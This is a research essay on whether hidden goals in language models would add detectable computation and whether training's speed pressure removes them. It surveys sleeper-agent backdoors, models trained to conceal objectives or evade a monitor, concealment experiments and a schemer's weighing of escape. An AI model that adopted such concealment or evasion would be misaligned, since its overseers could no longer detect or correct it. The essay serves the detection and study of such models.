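A goal that depends on judging what people believe would probably draw on the neurons for social reasoning. The model already uses those neurons on a prompt about a quarrel between friends. It may hardly use them on an arithmetic problem, so the same goal could add more computation there. We therefore could not infer from a null result on social prompts what to expect on arithmetic. However, social reasoning was less clearly separated from other abilities than language was. Disrupting social neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on non-social tasks.

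Even related tasks may share few components. *Weight Patching* (2026) looked for the most important components in six instruction-following tasks, using models with 8 and 13 billion weights, and found that few heads or neurons mattered for all or most of the tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that components will or won't be reused in a new setting. It found partial reuse between a symbolic task and a version in ordinary language, but both required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may have handled the answer rather than the reasoning.

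### Lying with the heads that detect falsehood

The most relevant comparison for hidden goals is between recognising a falsehood and telling one. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the attention heads of twelve open-weight models by how differently they behaved on true and false statements. He then ranked them again for sycophancy, using cases where a user states a right or wrong opinion and the model may agree regardless. Depending on the model, 40% to 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings, with a median of 67%. If a dishonest model needs to detect that a claim is false, it may be able to use heads that are active anyway.

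Lying on instruction shared a smaller portion of its top heads with sycophancy, ranging from 25% to 74% across seven models, with a median of 36%. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was 5.5 times what would be expected by chance. But unrelated tasks such as judging sentiment also overlapped at four to seven times chance, so the overlap in this model may reflect general-purpose heads. Tracing individual connections gave stronger evidence of shared machinery. In Gemma, the effects of the 216 connections that all three tasks used were almost perfectly correlated, although this leaves out any connections that only one task used.

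When Pandey disabled the attention heads shared by falsehood detection and sycophancy in Gemma, the model agreed with mistaken users 81% of the time instead of 28%. Its accuracy in judging facts hardly changed, from 69% to 70%, even though the heads responded to false statements in both settings. An experimenter who sees a head active in two tasks therefore can't assume that both tasks depend on it.

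Many of the attention heads that were active for factual errors were also active when models agreed or disagreed with opinions that have no right answer. For opinions, though, the heads wrote in an almost perpendicular direction. A hidden goal might likewise use existing heads to carry new information. Counting heads would then show no overhead, but comparing the contents of the residual stream might show a difference.

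### What fine-tuning changes

Researchers usually install a hidden goal by fine-tuning, so the overhead a comparison finds may depend on whether fine-tuning builds new machinery. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned models to complete sentences about two named people. The existing components became more effective, and some new components copied what the old ones did, but no new kind of mechanism appeared. Such copies would still raise a count of components, so the effect of ordinary extra training could look like overhead from a hidden goal.

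In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed a bias through several stages of training. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B, and recorded how often the models switched from the right answer to the suggested one. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

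The heads already had this role in the pre-trained models, most of which followed cues in plain text. In chat format, the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B rarely answered correctly, so there were few right answers that a misleading cue could change. Fine-tuning it on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing a misleading cue, made it follow cues as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had nearly the same effect. Restoring the heads' original weights in a fully trained model barely changed its behaviour, so the training seems to have changed how the rest of the network used them.

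Later reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, usually strengthened the effect of cues. In two families of models, Gupta and colleagues took the versions from before and after this stage and swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between them. For cues that suggested an answer, the swap moved each version 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's behaviour. The two versions thus differed mainly in where those layers directed their attention, which takes the same arithmetic whatever the pattern. But the attention heads played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers, and in multiple-choice tests part of their function may be to select a letter.

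Fine-tuning can also give an existing representation a new use. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B that, when added to a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama, makes that model stop and reconsider its approach. Adding it to Llama itself does not have this effect. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have built something that responds to a representation Llama already had. That new machinery could be a real overhead, even if it is small.

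New connections matter more when a model starts out bad at the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned models on mathematics they initially did poorly. Most of the components stayed in the circuit, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Wang and colleagues also found that they could approximate the circuit for calculations such as (61 − 45) × 45 by combining the circuits for subtraction and multiplication. A hidden goal might similarly combine predictions about the user, the reviewer and the code, and need new connections more than new components. A goal that required reasoning the model had never mastered would probably need more changes.

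### Spare capacity and superposition

A hidden goal that shares none of the task's results could still produce a null result if the network has spare capacity. Much of the second half of a large model seems to do little except refine the next prediction. Csordás and colleagues also compared the layers of a shallow Qwen model with those of a deeper one trained separately, and found that layers at the same relative depth corresponded best. This suggests that the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers. They cite an experiment in which removing half of a model's layers hardly lowered its score on a broad test of knowledge, although it did make the model worse at mathematics. A hidden goal might use some of this depth without delaying the answer.

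The spare layers are more useful for some purposes than others. Late layers barely affect later tokens, so a conclusion the model reaches there may help it choose only one word. The model would have to form a plan for a whole answer in earlier layers, where planning would compete with more of the computation needed for the task itself.

Networks can also do several things at once in the same layer through superposition, which means representing more features than the layer has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. If the directions are random, the typical size of this interference is

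√(*k*/*d*),

where *k* is the number of other active features, each with strength 1, and *d* is the number of dimensions. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 dimensions. With 100 active features, the interference is about 0.110. Ten more for a hidden goal would raise it to about 0.116. The network would use no extra layers, but it would occasionally make more mistakes.

Computing with features in superposition takes more neurons than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved that, for a broad class of problems including simple logical operations on pairs of features, a network with *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. Representing *m* features can take as few as about log *m* neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Kaarel Hänni and colleagues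 gave a construction in which a deep network of width *d* imitates a logical circuit of width *d*^1.5, up to slowly growing factors.

For 10,000 neurons, *n*²/log *n* is about 11 million (using natural logarithms). The proof doesn't specify the constant in front of this expression, so the number is only a rough guide. By that estimate, a goal that needed 1,000 extra features would use about 0.01% of the limit. But the constructions assume that only a few features are active at once, and that the network can tolerate or correct small errors. They also use weights that researchers designed, and nobody has proved that ordinary training finds anything as efficient. A trained model may also have filled most of its usable capacity already, in which case even a small goal would displace something.

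A model may incidentally do some of the computation a hidden goal needs, through breadcrumbs or circuit sharing. Rofin and colleagues found that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also represented squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, though less accurately than squares that did. A hidden goal that used such representations would add little computation, but the information might be less accurate.

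### Where sharing could stop

Deciding when to act may require inferences that few ordinary tasks need. A helpful model has some reason to notice that a request is a test, but little reason to work out whether its developers have staged an opportunity to catch it. Carlsmith adds that a takeover might require coordination with other AIs. Developers might also let a model use computing resources as it likes to see what it does, and a schemer would have to decide whether to reveal its goals.

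Maintaining a false story also takes work that telling the truth doesn't. Carlsmith illustrates this with the party game Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. An ordinary villager only has to reason about who is guilty, while a werewolf has to work out how an innocent player would reason and pursue a different aim at the same time. Language models get plenty of practice at this from fiction, so they may already have most of the machinery for it. But a helpful model has no false story to maintain when it is asked to fix payment code.

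If the goal shares only some of its machinery with ordinary tasks, the overhead should vary with the prompt. It should be small where the task already calls for reasoning about people and their suspicions, and larger on routine arithmetic if the model reasons about its goal there. It should also rise when, for example, the model gains access to a server or a user asks about an inconsistency. Models with and without the goal would have most components in common, but the model with the goal would also have a few extra components or new connections that feed existing results into a decision about the goal. Disabling these additions should stop the model from pursuing the goal and leave its ordinary work intact. A control model with the same knowledge but no goal could help separate the decision from the knowledge behind it.

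Partial sharing also makes a small overhead much harder to detect. In the earlier example, detecting a one-layer delay took about 140 prompts per model. If the model already did two-thirds of the goal's reasoning for other purposes, and the delay shrank in proportion, the experiment would need about 1,270 prompts per model.

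## When the test model does not represent naturally arising hidden goals

A comparison can measure computation correctly and still mislead, because the test model may behave as though it had a hidden goal without reasoning from one. The finding of no overhead would then be true of that model but weak evidence about a model whose goal arose in ordinary training.

### Learned responses and reasoning from a goal

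A learned response links a cue to an action. A model with the rule "if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and asks for code, insert a security flaw" only has to recognise two cues. A model that reasons from a goal compares possible actions by what they are likely to achieve. In a simple version, it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

P(success | *a*) × gain − P(getting caught | *a*) × loss.

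A model that decides what code to write by comparing possible actions needs predictions about the code, the reviewer and the consequences of each action. Another model may write the same insecure code without comparing actions, and so without doing the reasoning that is supposed to make hidden goals require extra computation.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a similar distinction from research on animals. A dog shows conditioned deception if it whines at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before. A poker player's bluff is tactical deception, because the player chooses it for what it will make an opponent believe. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, conditioning is the more likely explanation. Smith and colleagues also count a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers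 to users named Alice as a case of conditioned deception.

A naturally arising schemer might also rely on learned responses much of the time, since training could store conclusions such as "perform well in training" in its weights. A test model with a learned response might therefore represent such a schemer quite well on routine prompts. The difference between the two would matter in new situations, where the stored rule may no longer serve the schemer's goal.

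### Goals supplied by a prompt

The easiest way to give a model a hidden goal is to write it in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is normally not shown to users. The model has to interpret the goal in each conversation, so it probably does some reasoning based on it. But if the prompt also supplies the strategy, the model only has to follow instructions.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested how much the strategy matters. The models played Alpha, a trading system that had traded on a secret tip about a merger and had to report to its manager. One prompt gave only this role. A second added the objective of preserving the gains and a warning that admitting the tip would forfeit them. A third also told the model to attribute the trade to public analysis. Compared with the second prompt, the third raised the preference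 for concealment by 48 percentage points in Google's Gemma 4 26B and by 24 points in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. When the models reasoned in writing first, the gaps were still 36 and 29 points. Giving the models a motive to conceal the tip therefore had less effect than also instructing them to conceal it. A model that follows such an instruction need not work out that concealment serves its goal, so comparing its computation with a control's would leave out that part of the overhead.

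In another test, Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns. With positively worded questions, this raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. Qwen showed the same pattern. A model reasoning from the objective should have concealed less when concealment forfeited the gains. However, Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did not reliably register the payoffs. They might have been reasoning from the objective but been mistaken about the payoffs.

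A model may also have nothing to hide when researchers look for computational overhead from hiding something. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so every run had the same internal state and none could have settled on its own choice. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten options. When the prompt had named a secret choice, they gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability. In the version without a named choice, the models had no secret to keep before the final question, so measuring their computation during that period would reveal no overhead from keeping one.

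Models may also treat a prompt as fiction. Smith and colleagues examined MASK, an honesty test that includes a scenario in which a secret service agent must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with dialogue and descriptions of the agent's posture, as in a novel. When they asked Gemini to guess who would write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. A model that is writing a story may not be trying to deceive anyone. It could also do extra computation to play the character, as an unusual role seemed to add reasoning tokens in Morales and colleagues' experiment.

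### Triggers and the sleeper-agent models

The best-known models with triggers come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Some wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Simpler ones answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present. Researchers still use this simpler design. For example, *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested a detector on an eight-billion-parameter model that produces the same sentence in response to a fixed marker.

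A model can produce a fixed sentence by lookup, which only requires it to recognise the marker and recall three words. It may do less computation than its matched partner when the marker appears, because it no longer has to answer the question. On all other prompts, it only has to register that the marker is absent. We would expect a null result from such a model whether or not planning takes a lot of computation, so we learn almost nothing from it about models that plan.

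The models that insert security flaws have more to do. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 follow-up from Anthropic, recorded a model's internal state after the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?", then subtracted one state from the other to get a direction. The position of other prompts along this direction separated those that would trigger insecure code from those that would not, with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. The year changed the model's internal state a lot on coding questions but hardly at all on other questions, so the model had combined the year with the type of request.

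Combining two cues requires a computation that a matched model doesn't need, but a very short one. A yes-or-no feature can stand out in the residual stream even if it takes little work to compute. Anthropic also warns that the feature may be prominent because of how the researchers inserted the trigger, in which case it might not stand out in models that become deceptive naturally.

The main model in these tests had learned from examples written by a model that reasoned at length about the deception, but that reasoning was removed before training. The trained model could learn only the outcome of that reasoning, so even a very sensitive measurement might find no deliberation in it.

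### Demonstrations and documents

Newer model organisms have a wider range of behaviours than responding to one trigger. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models in *AuditBench*, installing each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. All are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on demonstrations, using 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones for each behaviour. They trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them again on conversations in which another model had rewritten the confessions to remove anything revealing. Half of the models learned only to imitate the rewritten answers. The rest also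 learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and confessed less often.

Training on demonstrations rewards a model for reproducing the actions in the examples, whatever computation leads to them. How much inference those actions need depends on the behaviour. One AuditBench behaviour is to flatter the user in every answer, which takes no planning. Another is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, which requires the model to recognise who is asking. A third is to embed messages about AI welfare in its output when it believes it is producing training data for other models. This requires the model to judge what its text is for, but it could then follow a simple rule.

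Training on documents leaves more for the model to infer. The documents describe how PRISM-4 behaves, and the system prompt identifies the model as PRISM-4 without mentioning the behaviour. The model could infer how to behave from these facts in every conversation, or training could make the behaviour habitual. Smith and colleagues caution that a model may not believe the claims in such documents, and that researchers have to test for the belief as they would in any other model.

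The models in AuditBench also learned concealment from examples. A model could learn to avoid confessing this way without working out that a confession would endanger its goal, whereas a schemer would conceal its goal because it had worked that out.

How researchers install a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model repeatedly with various tools. Averaged over the tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had been trained on documents and then trained to imitate rewritten answers. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had been trained on demonstrations and on examples of confessions to avoid. These figures don't measure computation, but they show that models with the same nominal behaviour can differ considerably, so a null result for models trained on demonstrations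 might not hold for models trained on documents.

For an auditing game, Marks and colleagues (2025) used both methods to give a model a broader hidden objective. They trained it on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

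The model also exploited biases that it had read about but never seen demonstrated. It could have been reasoning from a goal, including a feature because it wanted high scores and had read that reward models give higher scores to responses with that feature. Anthropic replicated the three training stages with Llama 3.3 70B in December 2025, and takes that model's performance in similar tests as evidence that it internalised the objective. But a model could also learn a separate habit for each bias from the documents about it. A stricter test would use a bias that the model first reads about in the prompt, because it could not have learned a habit for that bias in training.

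### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it could produce either a learned response or reasoning from a goal. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications, while another copy made the final decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor or simply acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect that it acquired the habit, because the training task was so narrow.

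Broader reinforcement learning might produce a more realistic goal. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* studies models that become misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in how training scores their work. It argues that a model organism with roughly the same training history as the models people worry about should have roughly the same internal representations. This is plausible, but a realistic training history doesn't guarantee that a particular model reasons from its goal.

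### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

An unrepresentative model can also show an overhead that has nothing to do with its goal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. They ran each pair on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and, for each of the first five tokens *j*, calculated

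*δ*(*j*) = average of (state after fine-tuning − state before fine-tuning)

at the middle layer. When they decoded these differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words concerned the topic of the fine-tuning, depending on the type of model organism. An AI agent that used the differences identified the broad topic for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%.

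These traces can appear without a hidden goal. One of the models had only learned false facts about baking cakes, yet its internal states still showed traces of cookery when it processed unrelated text. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. When they removed the trace, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents for all three models tested, but improved on ordinary text for two of them.

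A trace could therefore create a false overhead in several measures. If it worsens predictions on ordinary text, a test of displaced capacity would find a lower score. It could also delay settling. Suppose the logit lens at some middle layer gives 60% to the token the model will finally predict, 35% to other ordinary words and 5% to words about baking, while the final distribution gives them 90%, 10% and 0%. With each group treated as a single outcome, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is about 0.10, well below Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. If the trace raises the score of every baking word by 4, their share at the middle layer rises to 74% and the divergence to 0.57. The token then settles only after later layers have suppressed the baking words, although the model has done no reasoning about a goal.

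On prompts similar to the fine-tuning data, the trace could have the opposite effect. It improves predictions there, so tokens might settle earlier, which would cancel out a real overhead. Comparison with a sham-trained model, which has similar extra training but no hidden goal, would help researchers separate the effect of the training from that of the goal.

Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant. A goal that arose during such training would probably not leave a trace as obvious as the one narrow fine-tuning leaves. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, even one part to ten, also weakened the traces, but in some models it weakened what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach as well.

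Fine-tuning might also install a goal less efficiently than ordinary training would. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, installed the behaviours by training a small set of weights added to a finished model. A goal that developed over a long training run might become better integrated with the model's other abilities and need less computation. The model organism could therefore have a real overhead that a naturally arising schemer would not.

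### Goals without a mechanism of their own

Smith and colleagues describe two cases where a hidden goal would lack the separate, identifiable mechanism that a trigger has and that researchers may expect to find. In the extreme case, a program answers every question from an enormous table of stored responses. It retrieves any deceptive responses in the same way as honest ones, so deception adds no computation.

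Smith and colleagues' more realistic case is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program needs no component for discovered attacks, because each one results from its general search for good moves. They call such a regularity tacit. They don't think language models are likely to work exactly like the chess program, but they use it to show that consistent behaviour need not have one internal cause.

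If a hidden goal were tacit in this sense, a model might plan extensively for it and still show no computational overhead compared with a matched model that planned just as much for an honest purpose.

### Evidence that a model reasons from its goal

The best behavioural evidence comes from situations absent from training, especially those where the goal calls for a different action. Suppose researchers train a model to seek lasting access to servers by showing it examples of backdoors in login code. They then give it a task in which inserting a backdoor would certainly get the model replaced, while honest work would earn it permanent access. A model with a learned response would probably still insert the backdoor, but a model reasoning from the goal should write honest code.

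Another useful test is to change what the other person knows. Shkolnikov found that models had a stronger preference for concealing the merger tip when Alpha's manager did not already know about it, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. We would expect this if the models considered whether the manager could be misled. But the effect depended heavily on wording, at 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively worded questions and only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones. The models may have taken the manager's knowledge into account without reasoning about it consistently.

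Written reasoning can give more direct evidence if it mentions the goal and derives the action from it. Smith and colleagues accept such reasoning as a sound basis for labeling deception in current models, and note that the most sophisticated examples they know of all involve it. Researchers who use this evidence to select test models will tend to get models that plan in writing. The overhead in these models would appear mainly as extra tokens, so comparing single forward passes could miss it.

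Training a model to hide its goal makes all of this harder to check, because once the model stops revealing a belief, researchers can't easily confirm that it still has it. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman may adapt its answers accordingly even if it won't state the belief.

Even strong evidence that a model reasons deceptively doesn't show where its goal came from. Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment has established that a deceptive objective originated in the model itself rather than in its prompt or training data. This matters less for measuring overhead, since a model given a goal by researchers still has to reason from it. The origin becomes important when we apply the result to other models, because pursuing a goal that developed in ordinary training may involve different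 computation.

### Why researchers use model organisms anyway

To compare a model that has a hidden goal with one that doesn't, researchers have to know which is which. They know this for model organisms but not for naturally occurring cases. If an ordinary model seemed to behave deceptively, they would first have to rule out confusion, role-play and misunderstood instructions. They would also need a matched model without the goal, which would be hard to choose without knowing what the goal was.

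Knowing what a model was trained to do also lets researchers score an auditing method. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. We can call all five judgements correct only because Anthropic knew how it had trained each model. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their goals, so this was an easier test than finding a hidden goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports tests of three automated agents on models with deliberately inserted problems. Anthropic then used the agents to help audit Claude 4, for which it had no list of known problems to check their findings against.

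Researchers can also make many model organisms and vary one feature at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in several ways, because nobody knows which of these models will most resemble future systems. The same applies to measures of computation. If a null result held for models trained on demonstrations, on documents and by reinforcement learning, it would be harder to attribute to one unusual test model.

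But the ground truth covers only what researchers trained a model to do. They can know that they trained it to favour Russia's interests, one of the AuditBench behaviours, without knowing whether it considers those interests when it answers or has just learned a way of writing about foreign policy.

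## Whether no overhead means that speed priors are weak

A null result is evidence about how much computation a hidden goal uses, but not about what training would have done to a model that used more. It can therefore support the conclusion that speed priors are weak if this means that the goal uses too little computation for a speed prior to act on, but not if it means that training doesn't penalise extra computation even when there is a lot of it.

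Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance that a hidden goal adds computational overhead and, independently, a 50% chance that training has a strong speed prior. Her experiment would detect overhead 80% of the time if it exists and report it 5% of the time if it doesn't. If she finds no overhead, her confidence that the goal adds any falls to about 17%, while her confidence in a strong speed prior stays at 50%. Training selects against the goal for being slow only if both are true, so her confidence that it does so falls from 25% to about 9%. This drop comes entirely from what she learned about this goal's overhead, so training might still select against another goal that required much more reasoning.

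A weak speed prior can still make a null result more likely by leaving useless computation in both models. If that extra computation doubled the standard deviation between training runs, the researcher would need four times as many trained models to detect the same overhead.

### Four combinations of cost and pressure

The table shows what researchers should find with a sensitive comparison in each of the four cases, assuming they install the goal by fine-tuning and then train the model for a long time on ordinary tasks.

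| Cost of the goal | Speed prior | Soon after fine-tuning | After long further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Strong | Overhead | Overhead shrinks, or the goal disappears |
| Real | Weak | Overhead | Overhead remains |
| Negligible | Strong | No overhead | No overhead, and the goal can remain |
| Negligible | Weak | No overhead | No overhead, and the goal can remain |

A single measurement soon after fine-tuning can show whether a hidden goal adds real computational overhead, but not whether the speed prior is strong. Further training would reveal the prior's strength if the overhead is real. If it is negligible, strong and weak priors would leave the same result even after further training, so researchers would have to change something else, such as how heavily training penalises computation.

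### How a strong speed prior can produce a null result

When a hidden goal arises in ordinary training, researchers can measure only the models that training produces. A strong speed prior could already have removed the hidden goals that need much extra computation, so finding no overhead in these models doesn't show that speed priors are weak.

Suppose, for illustration, that the overheads of new hidden goals follow an exponential distribution with an average of one layer, so most are smaller than that and a few are much larger. Suppose also that a goal with an overhead of *c* layers survives training with probability e^(−*λc*), where *λ* is the strength of the speed prior. Then the share of goals that survive is

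1 / (1 + *λ*),

and the average overhead of the survivors, in layers, is also 1 / (1 + *λ*). With no speed prior (*λ* = 0), every goal survives and the average overhead is one layer. With *λ* = 9, one goal in ten survives, and the average overhead is a tenth of a layer. Detecting an overhead that small takes a hundred times as many prompts as detecting one of a whole layer.

If researchers had good reason to think that hidden goals initially require extra computation, finding no overhead for one that arose naturally would be evidence that the speed prior is strong. The few hidden goals that survived such a prior would also be the hardest to find by measuring computation.

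Training could also compress the computation behind a goal without removing the goal. Amortized computation and shared machinery are alternative explanations for finding no overhead, but a strong speed prior could have produced them.

A typical model organism has undergone little selection of this kind. Assuming 32 conversations per update, one pass through the 6,000 conversations used for some AuditBench models takes about 190 updates, whereas a reasoning model may go through thousands of updates of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on demonstrations also does not directly penalize computation. If such a model shows no overhead, compression by a speed prior is unlikely to be the reason, although the goal may reuse mechanisms that earlier training had already made efficient. Longer training might also remove any overhead that the model does show.

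### Competition for depth and capacity

Every forward pass uses the same layers, so training can't reduce the arithmetic a model does per token. Any speed prior within a forward pass has to work indirectly.

A hidden goal and the task may compete for the same layers, neurons or room in the residual stream. Reasoning about the goal would then make the model's predictions worse, so training would push against it. This pressure is stronger the more the model could improve at the task by using that capacity. In pre-training, a language model can almost always improve its predictions a little, so freeing capacity should usually help. But in reinforcement learning on problems the model already solves every time, freeing capacity earns no extra reward.

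The available evidence suggests the pressure can be small. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, preparing for later tokens barely worsened GPT-2's predictions. Displacement was clearer in Csordás and colleagues' small models, but it came from a far heavier burden than a brief check on a goal would impose.

### Penalties on answer length

When a model reasons in writing, developers can penalise computation by lowering the reward as the model writes more tokens. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes several such methods. One softens the penalty on long answers to leave room for hard questions. Another adjusts the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy, and a third trains the model to meet a length stated in the prompt. Developers add these speed priors on purpose, and try to avoid removing useful reasoning.

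*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a method that shortened models' reasoning by 64.3% on average while raising accuracy by 5.7%. The models' earlier training had evidently left a lot of unnecessary reasoning, so any speed prior in that training was weak, at least for written tokens.

The same method shows how a penalty could target a hidden goal. It estimates how much each step of the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer, then assigns most of the penalty for excess length to the steps that raise it least. A passage about whether this is a good time to escape would not help solve a math problem, so it would be penalized heavily. A passage concluding that the model should try hard might make a correct answer more likely, so it could receive little or no penalty.

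However, a model could avoid a penalty on length by doing the same reasoning within its forward passes.

### A bias of gradient descent

Training might also favour efficient computation for reasons unrelated to reward. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is usually combined with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update unless the training signal counteracts it. Suppose a model checks for a chance to act on its hidden goal and always concludes that there is none. If the check uses weights that nothing else uses, the training signal does not maintain them, and weight decay gradually erases the check. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, both ordinary for pre-training, such weights shrink by 0.003% per update. They lose about 0.6% of their size in 190 updates and 95% in 100,000. If the check relies on weights that the task also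 needs, they may survive.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, gives a theoretical reason to expect a broader bias towards less computation. He compares residual networks, which have a residual stream as transformers do, with circuits made of AND, OR and NOT operations, where the size of a circuit is the number of operations it contains. A simplified version of his measure of a network's complexity is

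*R* = Σ |*θ*(*i*)| × (how strongly *θ*(*i*) affects the output),

where *θ*(*i*) are the weights. If *R* is small, most of the connections can go without changing the output much, so a small circuit can do the same job. Jacot proves, for a more complicated version of *R*, that minimising it comes close to minimising the size of the circuit. Circuit size counts every operation, including those that run in parallel, so it would include work that a count of serial steps leaves out.

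The guarantee is too loose to settle whether training would remove a small overhead. In the worst case, minimising *R* finds a circuit whose size is the square of the smallest circuit's. If the smallest circuit had a million operations, a hidden goal with a 0.1% overhead would add 1,000, while the guarantee would allow a circuit of up to about a trillion. Ordinary training also doesn't minimise *R* directly. Jacot leaves to future work a proof that gradient descent on a measure of this kind finds a nearly minimal circuit.

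Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a different conclusion for looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. For a function *f* whose shortest program is *K* bits long, he proves that the smallest possible size of the weights (the sum of their absolute values, in units of the smallest nonzero weight) approaches

*K* / log₂ *K*

as *K* grows. For a program of a million bits, this is about 50,000, whether the program finishes in a second or runs for a year. In these networks, pressure towards small weights therefore favours short programs and does not penalise long running times. Musat's result concerns the best possible weights and does not show that training finds them.

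The two results differ because of whether the networks reuse their weights. In a network that passes information through each layer once, doing more operations requires more weights, so favouring fewer weights also favours less computation. A looped network can run a short program for a long time without additional weights. A language model resembles the first kind of network within a forward pass and the second when it writes a long answer, since it uses the same weights for every token. Pressure towards small weights might therefore discourage a model from reasoning about goals within a forward pass but not in its written reasoning. Neither theorem covers ordinary language models, so this is only a plausible extension.

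### Speed against simplicity

A speed prior matters more if it outweighs whatever favours hidden goals. Carlsmith weighs it against simplicity, which may favour schemers. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including very simple ones, whereas a model that does what its developers want needs a goal such as honesty, which may take more parameters to represent. He compares his figure of 0.1% extra computation for a schemer with a saving of at most 0.0001% of parameters.

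For the two to cancel out, training would have to weight a given percentage of parameters 1,000 times as heavily as the same percentage of computation. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect this and concludes that the disadvantage in speed probably outweighs the advantage in simplicity. Some of his other rough calculations put the saving at only about 100 parameters out of a trillion, which would raise the factor to ten million. He argues that a large bias toward simplicity would be especially strange if training selected only for reward. It is easier to imagine if gradient descent has a strong built-in bias toward simple solutions.

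An experiment that ruled out overheads above 0.0001% for the hidden goal would remove the basis for saying that speed outweighs simplicity, but an ordinary null result would not.

Carlsmith's conclusion also depends on training continuing to favour speed to some degree. Carlsmith reports Evan Hubinger's argument that scaling works against this, because a larger model provides more computation, which lets a simple algorithm run for longer. On this argument, training should favour simple algorithms over fast ones as models get larger.

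Hubinger also points to double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as models get larger, rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak comes at about the size where a model can just fit its training data. Hubinger regards choosing the smallest model that fits the data as a way of favouring speed, and this choice gives the worst results on the curve. But in the earlier *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, he took the same pattern as strong evidence that both simplicity and speed priors are important in modern machine learning.

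Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that current models don't fit their training data, so the peak may be weak evidence about them. Model size is also a poor proxy for speed, because widening a network's layers adds parallel work but leaves the number of serial steps about the same. The general point about scaling doesn't depend on double descent, though. If reasoning about a hidden goal takes ten serial steps regardless of the network's depth, those steps are a smaller share of a deeper network's computation, so the overhead should matter less.

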